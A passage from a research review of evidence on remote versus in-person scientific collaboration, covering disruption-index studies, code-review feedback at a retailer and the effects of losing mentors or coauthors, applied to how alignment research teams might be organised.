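Both studies find an average relative loss of about 4 to 6%. They differ mainly about the recent past, which Lin and colleagues did not examine separately. Lin's team tested for a change only at 2000, and found that the penalty for papers was 1.3 points before then and 0.8 afterwards. If the penalty stayed at 1.3 points until 2010, and half of the post-2000 papers appeared in each decade, the average of 0.8 would imply a penalty of only 0.3 points in the 2010s. The true split between the decades is unknown,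 but Lin's results are compatible with a penalty that had almost disappeared by 2020.

The studies also cover different teams. All the coauthors who split up in Chen's data had published together before, and most had worked at the same institution, so they presumably knew how the others thought. Lin's remote teams include people who may never have met. If a shared history makes remote work easier, teams like Chen's would be the first to benefit from better video calls, while teams that formed at a distance might still be at a disadvantage.

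Lin's and Chen's studies also define distance differently. A university researcher who collaborates with a company across the street counts as onsite in Lin's study but distributed in Chen's, so some of Chen's splits may have involved a move of a few hundred metres.

Chen and colleagues think that technology caused the reversal, because tools such as Slack, Zoom, Google Drive and Overleaf spread after 2010. When they tested this, they found that splitting did less harm in countries with more broadband subscriptions per person, though the result was significant only at the 10% level. Their estimates imply a penalty of 1 point with no broadband and almost exactly zero at the highest level in their data, about 0.6 subscriptions per person. Better connections might therefore explain why the penalty disappeared, but not why splitting up became an advantage.

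To explain the advantage, they suggest that members who move gain new colleagues and, now that it is easy to stay in touch, can pass on what they learn to the old team. After 2010, teams did better when a split took a member to a higher-ranked university. But the reported model has no separate term for how distributed teams in general changed after 2010, so this result may reflect the overall reversal as much as the quality of the new university.

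The recent estimates are also the least certain. A paper from 2019 had little time to collect citations before the data ended, and *D* is unstable when citations are few. Comparing papers only within the same field and year removes the average effect of this, but it would not help if distributed teams' papers attract early citations at a different rate from other papers.

Still, nearly all alignment research took place after 2010, with the tools Chen and colleagues have in mind, so the penalty from the 1970s or 1990s is a poor guide to what a distributed alignment team loses today. The most relevant case may be a group of fellows who spend three months together and then go home to different countries. If they keep working together, Chen's results give little reason to expect their later joint work to be less original.

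### Problems with the score itself

Both studies rely on *D*, and researchers disagree about how much it shows. The most public dispute is over a 2023 paper by Park, Leahey and Funk, which found that science and technology had become much less disruptive since 1945. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst, Algaba and colleagues argued that faulty records had produced most of that decline.

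If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show that later papers cite those references, so *n*ⱼ and *n*ₖ are both 0. One later citation is then enough to give the paper a *D* of 1, the highest possible score. In an open database of 40 million papers, Holst and colleagues found that 22% had a score of 1, and that 97% of those had no recorded references. They looked up 100 such papers and found that 93 had references that the database had missed. Such errors became rarer over time, so the average score fell. When they removed the papers with no recorded references, the decline disappeared.

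Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains after removing papers without references. Using their critics' statistical model, they estimated a fall of 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as large as the difference between an average paper and one by a Nobel laureate. They also found that a fifth of the entries they could match in their critics' database were not research. The database included editorials, obituaries and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which lack references because they don't need them.

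*Nature* published both sides in August 2026. By then the critics had changed their title to say that artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, according to their university (VUB, 2026). The two groups still disagree about whether the critics correctly reconstructed the original data, which come from a commercial database. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) argue that the dispute is a reason to make research on science more open.

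The artefact does not seem to explain the results on distance. In Lin's study, the DNA paper is in the top 1% with a score of 0.96, which would be impossible if a fifth of the papers had a score of 1. In Chen's data, the standard deviation of the score is 0.047, but it would be about 0.1 if just 1% of the entries had a score of 1. Both studies must therefore have left out nearly all the papers without recorded references.

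Hawley noticed that 5.65 million papers in Lin's data had no score. Lin and colleagues disclose that their results cover only papers with a score, of which there are 14,485,326, exactly the full sample minus the number Hawley counted. Leaving out the other papers can still affect the comparison. Both Lin and Chen had scores for about 72% of their papers, and Chen and colleagues explain that a paper needs at least one citation to get a score, so the papers left out of Lin's results are probably ones that nobody cited.

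This could matter a lot because the gap is so small. Papers by distant teams get more citations on average, so fewer of them may lack a score. Suppose that 30% of onsite papers and 24% of remote papers have no score. These shares are invented, but they fit the overall total. Disruptive papers would then make up 14.3% of all onsite papers (20.4% of the 70% with scores) and 14.8% of all remote papers (19.5% of the 76% with scores), which would put remote teams slightly ahead. The sign of the result may therefore depend on whether papers without a score are counted.

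*Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (2026) includes another objection, that large teams score lower simply because they cite more references. Suppose anyone who cites a paper has a 5% chance of also citing each of its references. If the paper has 10 references, about 60% of those who cite it cite none of them, so *D* is positive. With 30 references, only 21% cite none, and *D* is negative, although the idea in the paper is the same. Lin and colleagues controlled for team size, which should remove part of this problem, but not for the number of references.

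*The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference* (2025) defends the score. According to the paper, the score depends on how famous the most-cited reference is and how well the paper displaces its references, and the length of the bibliography makes no difference once these are taken into account. That answers the objection about length but raises a similar one. A team that cites one very famous paper will find it hard to get a high score, even if its own idea is new. If remote teams are more likely to cite famous work because that is what their members have in common, they will look less disruptive.

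The score also shifts with the growth of science. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* describes an argument by Alexander Petersen and colleagues that average scores should fall as researchers publish more papers and there is more to cite. When they reanalysed the data, disruptiveness appeared to have risen between 2005 and 2015. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) list several other groups that have challenged how researchers define and use the score. A general fall in scores means that comparisons between remote and onsite teams need careful controls for the year, which Chen's study has and Lin's mostly lacks.

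Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, go further and argue that the score rests on a misunderstanding of citation, which is a complex social practice. In alignment research, for example, a paper might show that a popular test for deception only measures the length of a model's answers. Researchers who discussed the finding would nearly always cite the original test too, so the paper would get a negative score, even if it had stopped a company from trusting a useless test. *D* thus tends to give low scores to work that depends on knowing which results to distrust, which is a large part of research judgment.

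Larrègue and Gingras were responding to an article in *Science* by Cui and colleagues (2026), who reported that scientists' work becomes less disruptive as they age. *Beginner's Charm*, a 2025 study, similarly found that teams with a larger share of first-time authors have higher disruption scores. Taken at face value, these findings are good news for alignment fellowships, since most fellows are new to the field.

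But beginners also tend to cite different work from experts, and less of the standard literature, which by itself would raise their scores. So the finding doesn't show that newcomers have better judgment or need less contact with experienced people. It does suggest another possible confounder in studies of distance, because members of onsite teams in Lin's data had been publishing for 9.6 years on average, compared with 11.8 years in remote teams. Lin and colleagues controlled for this average, but not for the number of complete beginners on each team.

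Park and colleagues mention that disruption scores have risen in some young or fast-moving fields, including AI. A new topic has few works that everybody cites, so a paper on it can easily get a positive score. In alignment research, *D* might therefore mostly reflect how new a topic is and only slightly how the team worked.

### Citations after the pandemic

The pandemic forced nearly all researchers to work remotely, so a drop in the quality of papers afterwards might show what they lost. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, looked for such a drop in 1.6 million preprints by 1.2 million authors. Preprints are useful here because they appear soon after the work is finished, while a journal may take a year or more to publish it.

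Venturini and colleagues counted how many citations each preprint received in its first year. Excluding papers about COVID-19, the average rose quickly from 2000 to 2008, rose slowly until 2020, and then fell. Two-year citations followed a similar pattern. The distance between coauthors grew over the same period, with a sharp rise after 2021. Venturini and colleagues suggest that the lack of spontaneous in-person meetings harmed the quality of research.

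The data give this explanation little support. Almost everybody went remote at once, so there is no comparison group, and the pandemic disrupted research in other ways. First-year citations also depend on how quickly other people publish and how completely the database records recent references. Any of these factors could have lowered the average without a change in the quality of ideas.

The timing does not fit remote collaboration as the cause very well either. Citations began to fall in 2020, but the share of collaborations between institutions kept declining until 2021 and rose only afterwards, when many offices had reopened. The study also does not break down the fall by how far apart coauthors were. If remote collaboration caused the fall, the fall should be larger for teams whose way of working changed more, and teams that had always worked by video call are the natural comparison.

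Lin's study seems to point the other way, since papers with more distant coauthors received more citations over five years. Venturini and colleagues plotted citations against distance and found that citations peaked within a certain range of distances instead of falling steadily. Chen and colleagues found that the same team got 6% fewer citations after its members moved apart.

These results can all be true because they measure different things. Distant teams tend to be larger, and successful scientists have more contacts in other cities, so papers by distant teams would attract attention anyway. Following the same team removes much of that advantage, and distance is then associated with slightly fewer citations. Chen's comparison is the best guide to what one team would lose by spreading out, while Lin's is more useful for knowing how papers by distant teams usually do. Neither is evidence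 that distance caused the fall after 2020.

### Thinking of ideas on a video call

An experiment can avoid most of these problems, but it is less like real research. In *Virtual communication curbs creative idea generation*, Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav (2022) randomly assigned pairs of people to work in the same room or by video call. Each pair thought of new uses for a product and then chose its best idea. Brucks and Levav ran this experiment in a laboratory, then ran a similar one with engineers at a company with offices in five countries.

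Pairs on video calls came up with fewer creative ideas than pairs in the same room, but they were no worse at choosing the best idea, and there was some evidence that they were better. Brucks and Levav traced the drop in ideas to where people looked. Pairs on calls kept their eyes on the screen and looked around less, which Brucks and Levav think narrowed their thinking.

Because participants were randomly assigned to use video, this is the best evidence that distance itself can reduce the number of ideas. It also fits Lin's finding that scientists conceive research less often with distant coauthors. But a short session on uses for a product is very different from designing a safety test. Researchers usually develop an idea over weeks, partly alone, so they may later think of ideas they missed during a call.

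Choosing among ideas, the part of the task that did not suffer, is also closer to what alignment researchers find difficult. The advice from Nanda, Olah and others is mostly about telling good ideas from bad ones, and a mentor does the same when rating a trainee's list of ideas. On this evidence, that exercise should work about as well by video call as in person.

If the explanation about eye gaze is right, some of the loss may be easy to avoid. Two researchers could each write down ideas before a call, or switch off their cameras and walk around while they talk. Brucks and Levav's results suggest these changes, but Brucks and Levav did not test them. Testing them would take an alignment team very little effort. The team could alternate between ordinary video calls and changed ones for a few months, and have someone outside the team rate the ideas without knowing which kind of call they came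 from.

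## Feedback between colleagues who sit together

Once an idea has become an experiment, someone else needs to check the code, the plan or the first graph for problems. The most detailed evidence on how distance affects this feedback comes from software engineers, and it suggests that people write fewer comments for each other when they no longer sit together. Colleagues can give written feedback from anywhere, so one would expect distance to affect feedback less than it affects meeting people or thinking of ideas.

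*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023) studies engineers at a large American online retailer. The June 2026 revision covers 2019 to 2024.

### A firm where colleagues review the code

Before an engineer at the firm can add an important change to the live code, colleagues have to review it. Usually one reviewer comes from the engineer's team and another from outside it. They attach comments to particular lines, and the engineer replies or revises. The average set of changes, which Emanuel and colleagues call a program, added 346 lines of code, and the average comment was 16 words long. Managers expected people to review when asked but did not reward them for long comments, so reviewers largely decided how much to write.

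The engineers were 29 years old on average and had been at the firm for 1.4 years. The main comparisons include only people based at the headquarters, whose teams took three forms before the pandemic:

- 49% belonged to colocated teams, with everyone in one building.
- 34% belonged to teams spread over two headquarters buildings, ten minutes' walk apart.
- 17% belonged to teams with some members in other cities or working remotely.

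When the offices closed in 2020, colocated teams lost more proximity than teams already split between two buildings. Emanuel and colleagues used this difference to run a difference-in-differences comparison of 637 engineers on colocated teams with 418 on two-building teams, based on 174,014 comments written between August 2019 and December 2020. They also studied the return to the office, when the firm asked people to come in two days a week in 2022 and three in 2023. The headquarters had only one building by then, so they compared colocated teams with teams spread over several cities.

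The analysis of the closures assumes parallel trends, meaning that feedback in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the closures. Feedback in both groups had moved in parallel over the preceding months. Who sat together was also partly a matter of chance, because teams often became split when somebody joined and no desk was free nearby.

Chance did not entirely determine which engineers were on two-building teams. Engineers who built tools for other employees wanted to sit near them, and they made up about 90% of the engineers on two-building teams, compared with 37% on colocated teams. If the pandemic affected their work differently from other engineering work, it could have distorted the result. The preferred estimates therefore allow monthly changes in feedback to differ by type of engineering work, age and length of service.

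### Fewer comments and fewer questions

While the offices were open, engineers on colocated teams received 23.9% more comments than similar engineers on two-building teams, or 1.92 more per program. After the closures, this advantage narrowed by 1.47 comments (95% range roughly 0.5 to 2.4), or about three-quarters. The paper reports the same change as 18.3% of the 8 comments per program that colocated engineers used to receive.

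The averages without any controls, calculated from the paper's estimates, show a similar pattern:

| Comments per program | Offices open | Offices closed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team in one building | 8.0 | 5.5 | −2.5 |
| Team in two buildings | 6.9 | 5.7 | −1.2 |

The whole difference came from teammates' comments. Comments from people on other teams, whose distance from the engineer had not depended on whether the engineer's team was colocated, changed by about the same amount in both groups. If colocated engineers had moved on to easier projects in 2020, reviewers from other teams should have commented less too. The same engineers also received about one more comment per program in months when their team was colocated than in months when it was not, but only while the offices were open. This comparison is based on 102 people.

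The number of people who reviewed each program hardly changed, presumably because the firm required reviews, but reviewers and engineers exchanged fewer comments. About half of the lost comments were first reactions to the code, and the rest were follow-ups after the engineer had replied. Colocated engineers had asked 48% more follow-up questions, but questions were rare, so this was one extra question every eight programs. One explanation is that people find it easier to admit in writing that they don't understand a comment if they have just spoken to the person who wrote it.

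Much of the lost feedback was substantive. Emanuel and colleagues hired 22 software engineers to rate 5,377 comments, then trained a statistical model on the ratings to classify the rest. By the model's classification, the number of helpful comments fell by 23%, and the number that explained their reasoning fell by 21%. Both figures are approximate, because the model's classifications matched human ratings only 64–78% of the time on comments outside its training data.

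Engineers under 29 lost 2.5 comments per program relative to their counterparts on two-building teams, while older engineers lost 0.4, which could be chance. Women lost 3.7 and men 1.0. Women received comments from 15% fewer people once they were remote, compared with 3% fewer for men, which suggests that women became more reluctant to ask. Proximity made no detectable difference for engineers who were neither young nor new to the firm.

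Harrington has since co-written a book in favour of working in person. Introducing *The perks of working in person*, an episode of a Harvard podcast, Laine Perfas (2026) says the case for the office applies especially to young people and new hires. The engineers' data support that emphasis, and give little reason to expect that experienced people would get more comments on their own work if they sat closer together.

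### A short walk and one distant colleague

Engineers whose teammates worked ten minutes away received no more feedback than engineers whose teammates were several states away. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the closures, because the engineers on geographically distributed teams were more senior and probably needed less advice. Emanuel and colleagues controlled for age and length of service, but the engineers may have differed in other ways.

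If the result is right, most of the benefit disappears within a short distance. Two alignment researchers who rent desks in different parts of London may comment on each other's experiments no more than if one lived in Toronto. They could still meet for dinner or go to the same talks, which may help them find collaborators. But a programme that brings people to one city and then spreads them over several offices may do little for everyday feedback.

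The finding also qualifies Catalini's conclusion from Jussieu that finding a partner is a bigger obstacle than working together at a distance. The engineers didn't need to find partners, since they shared a manager and met every day, yet they exchanged less feedback as soon as they were apart. People probably find a long walk or a scheduled call worthwhile when they are writing a paper together, but few will make that effort to ask one more question about a graph.

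Two engineers in the same building also exchanged 14.5% less feedback when even one teammate worked in the other building. To see whether the distant teammate caused this, Emanuel and colleagues looked at teams that hired somebody before the pandemic. In 16 teams that had all sat together, the new hire worked in the other building because there was no desk nearby. Feedback among the original members, who still sat together, fell by 1.7 comments per program relative to teams whose seating arrangement did not change with the new hire. With so few teams, the estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

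The likely mechanism is the firm's unwritten rule of "one Zoom, all Zoom". Each team met for ten to fifteen minutes a day to report progress and problems. If everyone was in the same building, they stood together, chatted before and afterwards, and asked each other to review their code. If one person was elsewhere, everyone joined a video call from their laptops, even people at neighbouring desks. Teams also met by video when a teammate was in the firm's second building, just as they did when one was in another state, because a ten-minute walk each way was too long for such a short meeting.

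People have good reasons for this rule. An employee quoted by Fortune (2025) described earlier meetings in which colleagues in the room could talk before and after the call, while those in Europe and Asia missed this. When everyone joins separately, that inequality disappears, partly because the people who would have been in the room lose those conversations too. Emanuel and colleagues did not record the meetings, so they infer the mechanism from what engineers told them and from the pattern of comments.

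Adding a remote member to an alignment team therefore also reduces the feedback that the other members give each other. An excellent researcher could easily be worth this loss, but the team may not notice it, because the others still sit together and the daily meeting still takes place. The people in the building could try to keep their conversations going by meeting for a few minutes after the call, but the study did not test this, and the remote member would again be left out.

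### Are split teams the problem, or remote work?

Defenders of remote work object that these results are evidence against splitting teams, not against remote work itself. If having a teammate in another building reduces feedback as much as having one in another state, they argue, an employer who wants more feedback should put teams together, and a rule about how many days people spend in the office doesn't address the problem.

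Data from the return to the office support much of this. Under the three-day rule, engineers on colocated teams came in on 41% of weekdays and those on distributed teams on 39%. When they came in, 64% of their teammates were also there on colocated teams, but only 33% on distributed ones. Multiplying the two figures shows that, on an average weekday, an engineer was in the office with about 27% of their teammates on a colocated team and about 13% on a distributed one.

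Many office workers now seem to be apart from some of their teammates even on days when they go in. Emanuel and Harrington surveyed 1,835 American graduates in full-time jobs for *Remote Work from the Office* (2026). On their latest office day, 71% had at least one teammate who was not there, half had no meeting that everyone attended in person, and 37% had at least one online meeting even though all its participants were in the same office.

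The objection is harder to reconcile with what happened when the offices closed. Two-building teams received 1.2 fewer comments per program than before, and colocated teams fell to about the same level. If the harm came only from dividing a team between people in the room and people outside it, two-building teams should have received more feedback once everyone was at home. Instead, fully remote teams at this firm did no better than split teams had done when the offices were open, and probably somewhat worse.

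The fall among two-building teams has no comparison group, so stress and childcare during the pandemic may explain part of it. The firm had also never planned to work remotely, and a company designed for remote work might have done better. Still, the data do not suggest that a team can recover this feedback by making everybody equally remote. Feedback seems to depend on how many of their own teammates people work beside, and both splitting a team and making it remote reduce that number.

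### Better code, at some cost to senior colleagues

More comments are useful only if they improve the work. After the three-day rule began, engineers on colocated teams were 2.2 percentage points less likely than those on distributed teams to add files that somebody deleted within six months. They were also 1.4 points less likely to introduce a bug so serious that colleagues immediately reversed the whole change. Across the firm, about 13% of programs contained such files and 3.5% contained such bugs.

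The gains were about twice as large for people who had been at the firm less than 16 months. Those under 29 also wrote much less discarded code. For bugs, however, tenure seemed to matter but age did not.

The appendix to the revised paper gives reason for caution. Between the closures and the three-day rule, the gap in discarded code widened by 3.0 points in favour of colocated teams. Measured from the two-day rule, it widened by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Much of the gap may therefore have opened while engineers were coming in 0.6 days a week and saw little of each other. The comment records also stop in December 2020, just as the code quality records begin, so nobody can check whether the engineers who received more comments were the ones whose code improved.

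Some of the benefit appears to last. While everyone was working from home, engineers who had previously been on colocated teams wrote less code that was discarded and introduced fewer bugs than those who had been on two-building teams. The more months they had spent on a colocated team, the better their code was. This would fit with their having learned from their neighbours and retained what they learned. But the study has no measures of code quality from before the closures, so they may have been better engineers from the start. Among people currently on the same team, the difference in bugs was smaller and no longer statistically significant, but the difference in discarded code remained.

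Some of this takes up senior engineers' time. Before the offices closed, senior engineers on colocated teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the firm's main codebase than those on two-building teams. After the closures, their output rose by 0.58 programs a month relative to the other group. Engineers counted as senior after 16 months at the firm, so many of these mentors were fairly new themselves, as mentors often are in alignment.

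The later data cover all of the firm's code and give a better estimate of the lost output. Under the three-day rule, engineers on colocated teams wrote about 12% fewer programs than those on distributed teams. The reduction was mainly among experienced staff. Lines added and files changed also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Reviewing other people's work probably took up part of that time, since most of the comments lost when the offices closed had come from senior engineers. Ordinary office conversation may have taken up some of it too. When Emanuel and colleagues presented the results at the firm, one senior engineer called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

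A manager who counted finished programs after a few months of remote work would probably judge it a success, because the loss would appear only later, in the work of people who had learned less. This may help explain why studies of experienced workers, including some trials of hybrid work, tend to find that people get more done at home. An alignment lab could make the same mistake if it judged a year of remote work by how many papers its senior researchers finished.

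### Who pays for training

Even an employer who understands this trade-off may provide too little training. Suppose a senior engineer spends 10 weeks training a junior one, and this adds 15 weeks' worth of work over the next five years. The employer gains 5 weeks if the junior engineer stays, but loses 2.5 if the engineer leaves for a competitor after two and a half years. The training still adds 5 weeks more work than it took, but the competitor gets half of the benefit. The economist Gary Becker described this problem in 1964. It applies more to general skills, which are useful elsewhere, than to knowledge of one firm's systems.

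During the closures, 1.2% of the retailer's engineers from colocated teams left for a better job each month, compared with 0.9% of similar engineers from two-building teams. By the end, almost a quarter of the colocated group and about a sixth of the two-building group had left. The difference was largest among young engineers and women, who had received the most additional feedback.

Training may not be the only reason they left. In slides for employers, Emanuel (2023) suggested that people used to in-person contact left because they had lost it. If lost contact were the whole explanation, one would expect resignations for other reasons to rise too, but the study found no such increase. The reasons come from exit interviews, though, and someone who had stopped enjoying the job might politely say they were leaving for a better one.

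In the 2023 version of their paper, Emanuel and colleagues reported that proximity held back pay rises at first but increased them in the long run. But in the 2026 version, total pay was similar for the two groups before and after the closures. The researchers suggest that the firm rewarded people for doing better than their teammates, so someone on a well-trained team gained nothing from being well trained. Underpaying such people makes it easier for a competitor to hire them.

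The firm also hired fewer beginners when it could not seat them near colleagues. Engineers under 29 made up more than half of its new engineering hires before the closures and after the return, but less than a third during the closures. The labour market also changed in other ways at the same time, but if distributed alignment labs respond as the firm did, newcomers will find it harder both to get a first job and to learn once they have one.

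Alignment differs from online retail in that a lab's goal of making AI safer may not suffer when a researcher it trained leaves for another safety team. Funders who care about the whole field can therefore pay for mentoring that no single lab would find worthwhile. Labs themselves can follow Emanuel's 2023 advice to organise on-the-job learning formally and reward senior people for mentoring. That should matter more for a remote team, whose members cannot count on learning from colleagues at neighbouring desks.

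### From code review to research advice

Some of an alignment researcher's work is similar enough to the engineers' that the results probably carry over. Suppose a newcomer writes a script to measure how often a language model hides its mistakes from users. A reviewer notices that the script counts every refusal to answer as honest, which makes the model look more honest than it is. This is an ordinary code review, and the newcomer learns more if the reviewer explains why that is a mistake and answers a follow-up question. Emanuel and colleagues compare review comments to feedback on a draft paper.

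The same reviewer might never ask whether hidden mistakes in today's model reveal much about deception in a more powerful one. By the time code reaches review, somebody has already decided that it is worth writing. Comments in the study mostly concerned how a program worked and whether the engineer had tested it. The measure of discarded code comes closest to capturing the choice of problem, because engineers deleted some files when the firm gave up on a feature. But they deleted others because the code was a mess, and the figures don't distinguish the two. The study therefore supports sitting together as a way to learn to run experiments well, but provides almost no evidence about learning which ones to choose. Bad advice on that choice also takes much longer to discover than a serious bug, so newcomers who receive more advice may only absorb more of their colleagues' preferences.

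Distance could reduce feedback on research plans more than it did on code. The retailer required code reviews, so remote engineers still got feedback, though less of it. Many decisions in a research project need nobody's approval, so a newcomer who feels awkward about sending a message may get no comments at all on their choice of dataset or their decision to abandon an experiment.

A distributed alignment team could copy the firm's rule and require two people to comment on every experiment plan before anyone runs it. Even on colocated teams, nearly half of the comments on code came from outside the team, so people will give a good deal of written feedback to colleagues they don't sit beside if the organisation asks them to. The second round, in which the newcomer says what is still unclear, is harder to replace. The team could preserve it by holding a short call after each written review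 and expecting the newcomer to bring at least one question.

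## Mentors, coauthors and whether they need to be near

A colleague who reviews an experiment plan can catch a mistake in it, but a mentor who works with a newcomer for months or years can change which experiments the newcomer thinks of in the first place. Evidence that mentors matter does not show that they have to be nearby. A student in a famous department has an excellent supervisor and also works close to them, so comparing that student with students elsewhere can't show which of the two helped.

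### Students who lost their professors

The value of a good mentor is hard to measure, because promising students seek out successful mentors. Among people who earned doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938, 25% of those from the ten best departments later became full professors, compared with 12% from the others. But outstanding students commonly transferred to Göttingen or Berlin to finish their studies, and these students might have done well anywhere.

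*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) uses the Nazi purge of the universities to get around this problem. In April 1933, a new law expelled Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants, and most professors were civil servants. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 18% of their mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of 17, while Hamburg and Munich lost none. Many posts stayed empty for years, partly because the German states did not want to pay both a pension to the expelled professor and a salary to a successor.

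Waldinger scored each professor by the citations to their papers from 1925 to 1932, and averaged the scores within each department. Expulsions lowered the average in some departments and raised it in others, depending on whether they removed stronger or weaker professors. Aachen's technical university, for example, lost three of its seven mathematicians, and its average went up. Waldinger could therefore use difference-in-differences to test whether the quality of the remaining professors affected students' careers.

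His sample covers all 690 people who completed a mathematics doctorate in Germany in those years. The table shows the estimated gain from a department one standard deviation higher in quality, a fairly typical difference between departments.

| Outcome | Average student | Gain from a better department |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
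| Received any citations over a lifetime | 30% | +16 points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11 | +6.3 |

These effects were large and lasted for decades. Mathematicians need little equipment, so the students probably suffered from losing people rather than facilities.

Selection could still play some part, because strong students may have avoided the depleted departments after 1933. Waldinger controlled for fathers' occupations in some estimates, which would catch a change in students' social background but not in their talent. Leaving out Jewish students, whom the regime also persecuted, did not change the results. Students who lost their supervisor halfway through a thesis would also have been delayed, however good the supervisor was.

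The study measures the quality of whole departments, so it can't separate the effect of a student's own supervisor from that of other lecturers in the department. It also can't separate the effect of losing a mentor from that of losing only the mentor's presence, because most of the expelled professors emigrated quickly and, as Waldinger notes, could hardly go on supervising their students from abroad. We therefore don't know how those students would have done with weekly video calls with their supervisors.

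### Students of future prizewinners

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied individual mentors using databases that record who advised whom, covering nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. A mentor with a famous prize can pick from the best applicants, so they compared students who trained with a mentor before the mentor won one with students whose mentors had similar records at the time but did not go on to win.

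The students of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win a prize, join the US National Academy of Sciences or become what Ma and colleagues call superstars. "Superstar" is a broad category, since Uzzi told Chemistry World that it involves being among the most cited 25% in a field. Prizes and academy membership are much rarer, so most students get neither even with a fourfold increase.

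Matching mentors on their records removes only some of the selection effect, because people in a field often know who is doing exceptional work years before a prize committee does, and ambitious students hear about it. A mentor who later wins a prize can also nominate former students for honours and write influential references. Either would make these students more likely to succeed, even if the mentor taught them nothing more than other mentors would have. The result makes it likely that good mentors matter, but the factor of two to four probably overstates the effect of their teaching.

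The most successful students studied original topics rather than continuing their mentor's work, and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with the mentor. This fits better with mentors passing on something general, such as the ability to recognise a good problem, than with them mainly passing on a promising topic, since students would then be expected to gain by staying with it. But the most able students are also the most likely to choose their own topics, so a student who changes topic because of this result may gain nothing. For an alignment trainee, it is at least a reason not to worry if they end up disagreeing with their mentor's agenda.

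Training with more than one mentor may help too. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, analysed 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained as both doctoral students and postdocs. Postdoctoral mentors were a better predictor of the researchers' success than doctoral mentors. Researchers who combined different expertise from their two mentors in their own work were also more likely to succeed. Selection is a bigger problem here, because leading labs can already see how good people are when they apply for postdoctoral posts. Who someone's postdoctoral mentor is may partly reflect ability that the doctoral mentor helped to build.

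### Losing a neighbour and losing a coauthor

The expulsions also took colleagues away from the professors who stayed. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) examines whether the physicists, chemists and mathematicians among them published less afterwards. It covers everyone in these subjects at all 33 German universities from 1925 to 1938.

He found no sign that professors published less after losing excellent colleagues. Output in departments that lost many such people changed little relative to output in departments that lost nobody. The result was the same when he counted only colleagues in the same specialism, such as other theoretical physicists. The published version, *Peer effects in science* (2011), adds that even very distinguished scientists did not affect the output of those around them.

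A finding of no effect can mean that two effects cancelled out. The remaining professors had more teaching to do and worked in departments in turmoil, but this should have reduced their output and made the dismissed colleagues look more valuable than they were. The more worrying possibility is that the remaining professors gained from the dismissals, for example through a better chance of promotion or the use of a dismissed colleague's laboratory. But Waldinger found no link between the dismissals and promotions, and the results were similar for mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who had no laboratories to take over.

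Losing a coauthor of average quality did reduce a scientist's publications, by about 13% for physicists and 16.5% for chemists. Mathematicians wrote too few joint papers for an estimate. The drop appeared only when the collaboration was active, meaning the two had written together in the previous four years. Part of the drop is the end of their joint papers, but Waldinger also found evidence of a wider effect. Many of these coauthors worked at different universities and kept in touch by letter, so scientists could evidently work together usefully at a distance long before email.

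Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, found something similar in modern medicine. They studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, and 5,267 of their coauthors on the staff of American medical schools. They matched nearly all of these coauthors with a scientist of similar age and output whose own eminent coauthor had not died. After the death, the coauthors' output, weighted by how often each journal is cited, fell by about 8%. Papers they wrote without the eminent scientist fell by about 5%, so the loss of joint papers doesn't explain the whole decline. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and their output did not recover.

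Azoulay and colleagues then tested which coauthors lost most. The percentages in the table follow from their estimates.

| Coauthors of the star | Change in output after the death |
|---|---|
| At the same institution | −5% |
| Elsewhere | −9% |
| Quarter with the most similar research topics | −17% |
| Less similar topics | −6% |
| Only ever in the middle of the author list with the star | +1% |
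| Other coauthors | −9% |

The difference by topic was just significant at the 5% level. The difference by location was not significant, and coauthors near the star lost less than those far away, the opposite of what we would expect if neighbours gained most. Coauthors who may hardly have known the star, because they appeared together only when the coauthor was in the middle of a long list of authors, seem to have lost nothing, though the difference between them and other coauthors was significant only at the 10% level. The other coauthors therefore seem to have lost a source of ideas in their own area, which they could reach only by knowing the star reasonably well.

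The estimated effect of location is imprecise because only about 13% of the coauthors in the analysis shared an institution with the star. It is consistent with nearby coauthors' output holding up 4% worse than that of distant ones, or 13% better. Azoulay and colleagues also warn that the estimate mixes several effects. For example, coauthors at the star's institution may have lost an ally in the competition for laboratory space, or the university may have given them extra help.

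Another limitation matters more for newcomers. The study records where coauthors worked when the star died, on average nine years after the pair had last published together. Someone classed as distant may have spent years in the star's laboratory before taking a job elsewhere. The data can therefore show that a coauthor need not stay nearby to remain valuable, but not whether the two could have formed the relationship at a distance. The coauthors were also established academics, on average about 24 years past their last degree. The younger they were, the more they lost, and those more than 25 years past their degree showed no clear loss.

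A star scientist's death does not necessarily set back the whole field. A follow-up study, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that newcomers from other fields filled the gap, while competitors within the field did not. If a dominant researcher's views had kept outsiders away, the researcher's death may explain both the coauthors' loss and the newcomers' gain. In a small field like alignment, a few influential mentors could likewise help the people around them while putting off people who think differently.

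### What people learn from distant coauthors

The number of papers someone publishes is a poor measure of how much they learn, because they can be productive with a distant coauthor by doing the part of the work they already know how to do. Frank van der Wouden, a geographer at the University of Hong Kong, and Hyejin Youn of the Kellogg School of Management tried to measure learning itself, using 17.6 million publications by 1.7 million scholars, going back to 1975.

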